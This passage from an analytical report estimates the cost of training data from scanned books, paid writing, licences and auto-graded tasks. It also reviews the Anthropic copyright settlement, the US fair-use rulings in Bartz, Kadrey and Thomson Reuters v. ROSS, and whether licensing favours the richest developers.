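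The exact totals are secret. If $30 million paid for three million books (invented figures within the reported ranges), each book cost $10 to buy and scan. The 1.07 million books in the licensing example would then cost about $11 million, or one five-hundredth of the price of licensing them. The cost per token used is higher, because Anthropic selected only a fraction of its scanned books for each model.

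Authors earn nothing when a developer buys used copies of their books to scan, and they have no say in it. Scanning therefore suits a developer that only wants to stay within US law, as Alsup reads it, but not one that requires consent. A developer that requires consent could still scan public domain books, which cost about as much to scan and need nobody's permission.

Supply may become a problem as more companies buy books. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’* (Sataua, 2026) describes a spreadsheet of 3,001 titles that the company 2077AI sent to antiquarian booksellers in the Netherlands, asking for delivery to China. Most were academic books published in 2020 and 2021. The company did not say why it wanted them, and several booksellers thought the message was a scam. Anthropic told Sataua that it buys through ordinary commercial markets and that none of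 its data programmes acquire or destroy rare books.

### Paying people to write

Kandpal and Raffel, who also worked on the Common Pile, estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They deliberately chose low figures, assuming that writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a novel would cost $150.

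For every model, the writing would still have cost at least ten times as much as the training, and for GPT-4 it would have cost 300 times as much. Real writing costs far more than this method estimates. The fifteenth edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost $32 million to produce, not counting printing, but the method puts it at $85,560.

These figures support the moral claim that models depend on a vast amount of unpaid work, but they are a poor guide to what a licence should cost. The owner of an existing article doesn't have to write it again, and can license it to several developers. A developer also doesn't need to replace every page it gives up, because many pages repeat facts that appear elsewhere.

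Paying for new writing makes more sense for filling a specific gap. Suppose a developer limited to open text wanted a billion tokens of recipes, repair instructions and personal stories. If people wrote 600 usable words an hour for $20, the work would cost $25 million and take 1.25 million hours, or about a year for 625 people. The developer would have clear consent, but if it also refused AI-written text, it would have to stop the writers from using chatbots. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that at least a third of the workers on one summarising task had used a language model.

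Paid work achieves more in post-training, where the quality of examples matters more than their number. Kandpal and Raffel cite pay of about $1 to $50 an hour for people who label and write AI training data. At the top rate, 100,000 examples that each took an hour would cost $5 million. Specialists such as doctors would charge more.

Alsup's order also supports the idea that paid work can replace books. Anthropic valued books as examples of good writing, but Alsup accepted that the company could have trained its models without them by spending more on staff writers, engineers to improve bad examples, and further training. The order includes no estimate of the extra cost.

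### The bill beside a training run

Renting chips for a large training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, excluding staff, experiments and failed runs. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The table compares this cost with several ways of paying for 100 billion tokens, equivalent to 1.07 million books of 70,000 words.

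| Basis for the price | Per book | 100 billion tokens | Compared with the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used copies, bought and scanned | $10 (assumed) | $11 million | 0.08 times |
| New writing at the median minimum wage | $150 | $160 million | 1.1 times |
| HarperCollins licence, three years | $5,000 | $5.4 billion | 38 times |
| New writing at the *Britannica*'s cost per word | $56,000 | $60 billion | 430 times |

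A hundred billion tokens is less than 1 per cent of the 16 trillion that suit a training run of this size. At HarperCollins's price, licensed books can therefore be only a small part of a leading model's pretraining data.

Kandpal and Raffel call for research on how to divide a fixed sum between data and compute. We can estimate this roughly with the scaling law. Adding 100 billion tokens to the Common Pile's 460 billion, and training on all of it sixteen times, would reduce the gap in loss with a developer that has 36 trillion fresh tokens from 0.025 to 0.021. At 10²⁶ operations, a developer with plenty of text could lower its loss by the same amount with about 35 per cent more compute, which would cost $50 million to rent, less than 1 per cent of the price of the licences.

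This comparison leaves out what the books contain, and extra compute helps a developer less when it is short of text. It still suggests that licensing books at $5,000 each just to add more text is bad value. Licensing a few thousand books on a subject the model handles badly could be worthwhile. A thousand medical textbooks would cost $5 million at that price, though textbooks may well cost more than the titles HarperCollins chose.

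### Practice tasks that software can mark

For mathematics and programming, a developer can replace some text with problems whose answers can be checked automatically, like those the Apertus team added in version 1.5. The model can attempt each problem many times, so one problem can supply far more training material than the few hundred words it contains.

Simple tasks can be very cheap to make. In *SWE-smith* (2025), John Yang and colleagues spent less than $2,000 to make 50,000 software repair tasks from 128 open projects. They inserted bugs and kept those that made the projects' own tests fail. Language models wrote many of the bugs, so a developer that refused AI-written data would have to rely more on ordinary programs that alter code by fixed rules.

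Realistic tasks cost much more, because somebody has to build working copies of the software people use at work. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. Developers don't publish how long these environments take to build.

The method works unusually well under data restrictions, because a developer can create new programming problems without using material from blocked websites. But software can only mark answers it can check. The method can't teach a model medical facts missing from its corpus, or judge whether a story is good. It also gives a developer that limits its data no advantage over its rivals, who build the same kinds of tasks.

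### What the Anthropic settlement paid for

A developer that refuses pirated books spends more on text but avoids the risk of a very large copyright settlement. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies before it began buying print books. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of them by the time of approval.

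This works out to about $3,000 a book before $102 million in lawyers' fees is deducted. The author and publisher divide what remains. The statutory minimum for ordinary infringement is $750 a book. The maximum is $150,000, which would have come to $72 billion for all the books.

The settlement covers only Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of the listed books, up to 25 August 2025, and does not include a licence. Authors can still sue over later conduct or over what Claude writes. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, except any it is legally required to preserve as evidence. It told the court that it had not used either of the two pirate libraries in the settlement to train any model it released commercially, so the payment is poor evidence of what training on a book is worth.

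Buying 482,000 used books at $10 each would have cost about $5 million, one three-hundredth of the settlement. Licensing them at HarperCollins's price would have cost $2.4 billion for three years, more than Anthropic paid. The settlement therefore gives developers a strong financial reason to avoid pirate sites, but not to choose licences over second-hand books.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is also a poor guide to how much developers save by honouring opt-outs, because it concerned books the company had downloaded from pirate libraries. No comparable settlement has covered training on pages whose owners had blocked crawlers. A developer that deletes those pages may avoid a future lawsuit, but it can't yet reliably estimate how much money that would save. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $183 billion, could bear the $1.5 billion payment, but a payment of that size would bankrupt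 most small developers.

### What the courts have decided

US judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the work. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

On 23 June 2025 Alsup ruled that training Claude on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". He found that scanning purchased books was also fair use, on the narrower ground that Anthropic had replaced each print copy it owned with a searchable one, destroyed the original and given no copies to anyone else. Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, even if Anthropic meant to train on some of them. The settlement ended the case before a trial on the pirated copies.

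Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey*, for much narrower reasons. Chhabria thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works and reduce the reward for writing. The thirteen authors who sued lost because they had presented no real evidence of this. The ruling binds only them, and it leaves open a claim that Meta also distributed pirated books while downloading them.

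Chhabria called the argument that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology "ridiculous". If protected works are as necessary as the companies say, Chhabria wrote, the companies will find a way to pay for them. Like the Copyright Alliance's comparison of licences with chips, this answers the claim that AI development would become impossible, but not the claim that a developer would fall behind its competitors.

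Both judges agreed that authors could not count lost licence fees for AI training as harm to their market. Chhabria considered the argument circular, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee, so every unpaid use would count as harmful.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a different approach in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* on 29 September 2026. ROSS had built a search tool for lawyers that competed with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. After Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, ROSS trained the tool on memos that another company had based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points in court decisions. The court held that this was not fair use. According to the National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, ROSS had copied about 25,000 headnotes to build a direct substitute, although it could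 have trained on the decisions themselves, which are free.

The court also counted harm to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data, even though Thomson Reuters had not licensed them to others for that purpose. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Baker Botts, finds this hard to reconcile with the two California rulings. It suggests that the rulings could be consistent if lost licence fees matter only when the training is not transformative.

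If other courts follow the Third Circuit, each licence a cautious developer signs could help show that a market exists, and so weaken the defence of rivals that take the same kind of material for free. But Baker Botts expects disputes over which deals count. A court may ask whether a price that also covers displaying articles is relevant to training, and how much weight to give a licence that settled a lawsuit.

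### What remains undecided

No federal appeals court had ruled on training generative AI by early November 2026. The Third Circuit's ROSS ruling concerned a tool that found existing passages and could not write new ones, and the court expressly distinguished it from generative models. The Third Circuit's decisions also don't bind the courts in California or New York, where most of the large cases are. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) notes that the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending.

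Those suits could settle whether Chhabria's theory of a flooded market succeeds when authors bring evidence for it. It is also an open question whether ignoring a website's opt-out weakens a developer's claim to fair use. Neither California ruling depended on this, because the disputed copies were of books.

This uncertainty affects how far a restrained developer falls behind. If appeals courts adopt Alsup's view, rivals in the United States can keep training on almost any text they obtain lawfully, paying only for copies. If the courts adopt Chhabria's, those rivals may have to license the same works, and a developer that has already paid for them would lose most of its disadvantage in the American market.

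### Whether licensing favours the richest developers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief in support of Meta in *Kadrey*, has argued that compulsory licensing would protect the large companies it is meant to restrain, because they can pay and newcomers can't. Kandpal and Raffel, who want authors to be paid, share the worry. They examined ten companies and found that, at the very low wage they assumed, writing the training text would have cost eight of them more than 10 per cent of a year's revenue, and three of them more than a full year's revenue.

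When the price is a fixed sum for each work, developers with fewer customers pay more per customer, because a million books at $5,000 each cost $5 billion whoever trains on them. Copyright owners may also prefer to negotiate with a few large buyers, since each contract takes time.

But copying without a licence also has fixed costs. Buying and scanning millions of books costs tens of millions of dollars, and defending a lawsuit can put a small company out of business. ROSS closed in early 2021 and blamed the cost of its legal case, which it lost on appeal five years later. Established companies also have the advantage of older web crawls, so a newcomer starts behind even if nobody has to buy a licence.

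One option is collective licensing, which The Scholarly Kitchen defended and which would let a small developer sign one contract instead of a million. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced in April 2025 that it was developing such a licence for AI training. The licence would solve the problem Meta described, that some publishers didn't hold the rights and some authors had nobody to represent them.

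A single contract makes licensing simpler but not necessarily cheaper, so the effect on small developers depends on how the organisation sets its fee. Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties, which would give authors a share of the revenue a model earns. At a hypothetical rate of 2 per cent, a company with $5 million in revenue would pay $100,000, and one with $20 billion would pay $400 million. Tying the fee to revenue answers most of the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection, but it doesn't settle what to charge developers that give their models away, as the Apertus team does.

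Public corpora help small developers more directly, because anyone can use the Common Pile without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer. But they don't contain the recent books and journalism that a licence would provide, so a legal duty to license could still leave a poor developer with a narrower range of text than a rich one.

### A rich developer and a poor one

A cautious developer that can afford a run of 10²⁶ operations has little financial reason to ignore opt-outs. By the scaling estimate, making up for the smaller quantity of text takes about 9 per cent more compute, or $13 million at the assumed rent. The developer could spend a similar amount on licences for medical sites, the only group of blocked pages for which Fan and colleagues found a consistent effect. It could then test whether the new text improves the model before buying more.

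Even a rich company can't easily replace all the data it loses by restricting itself to licensed and open text. It can license newspapers, journals and textbooks, but much of the everyday web belongs to people who have no agent and haven't set a price for their work. Paying for new writing can fill some of that gap, but it can't quickly reproduce the range of subjects on millions of small websites. The company should expect to remain behind on some of those subjects until collective or opt-in licensing schemes grow.

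A poor developer usually runs out of compute before running out of text. The longer Comma run, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, would cost about $120,000 at the same rental rate, which is enough to license 24 books from HarperCollins. The Common Pile already has enough distinct text for a model about three times as large, and Fan and colleagues have published lists of sites that restrict crawling, so honouring opt-outs takes little more than keeping those lists up to date.

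A small developer won't match the leading models under any data rule, so fear of falling behind them is a weak reason to scrape. Its biggest shortage is good everyday writing, which others could help pay for. If a foundation or government spent $25 million on a billion tokens and released them under an open licence, every small developer could train on them. The largest companies could use the text too, but they already have plenty of their own.
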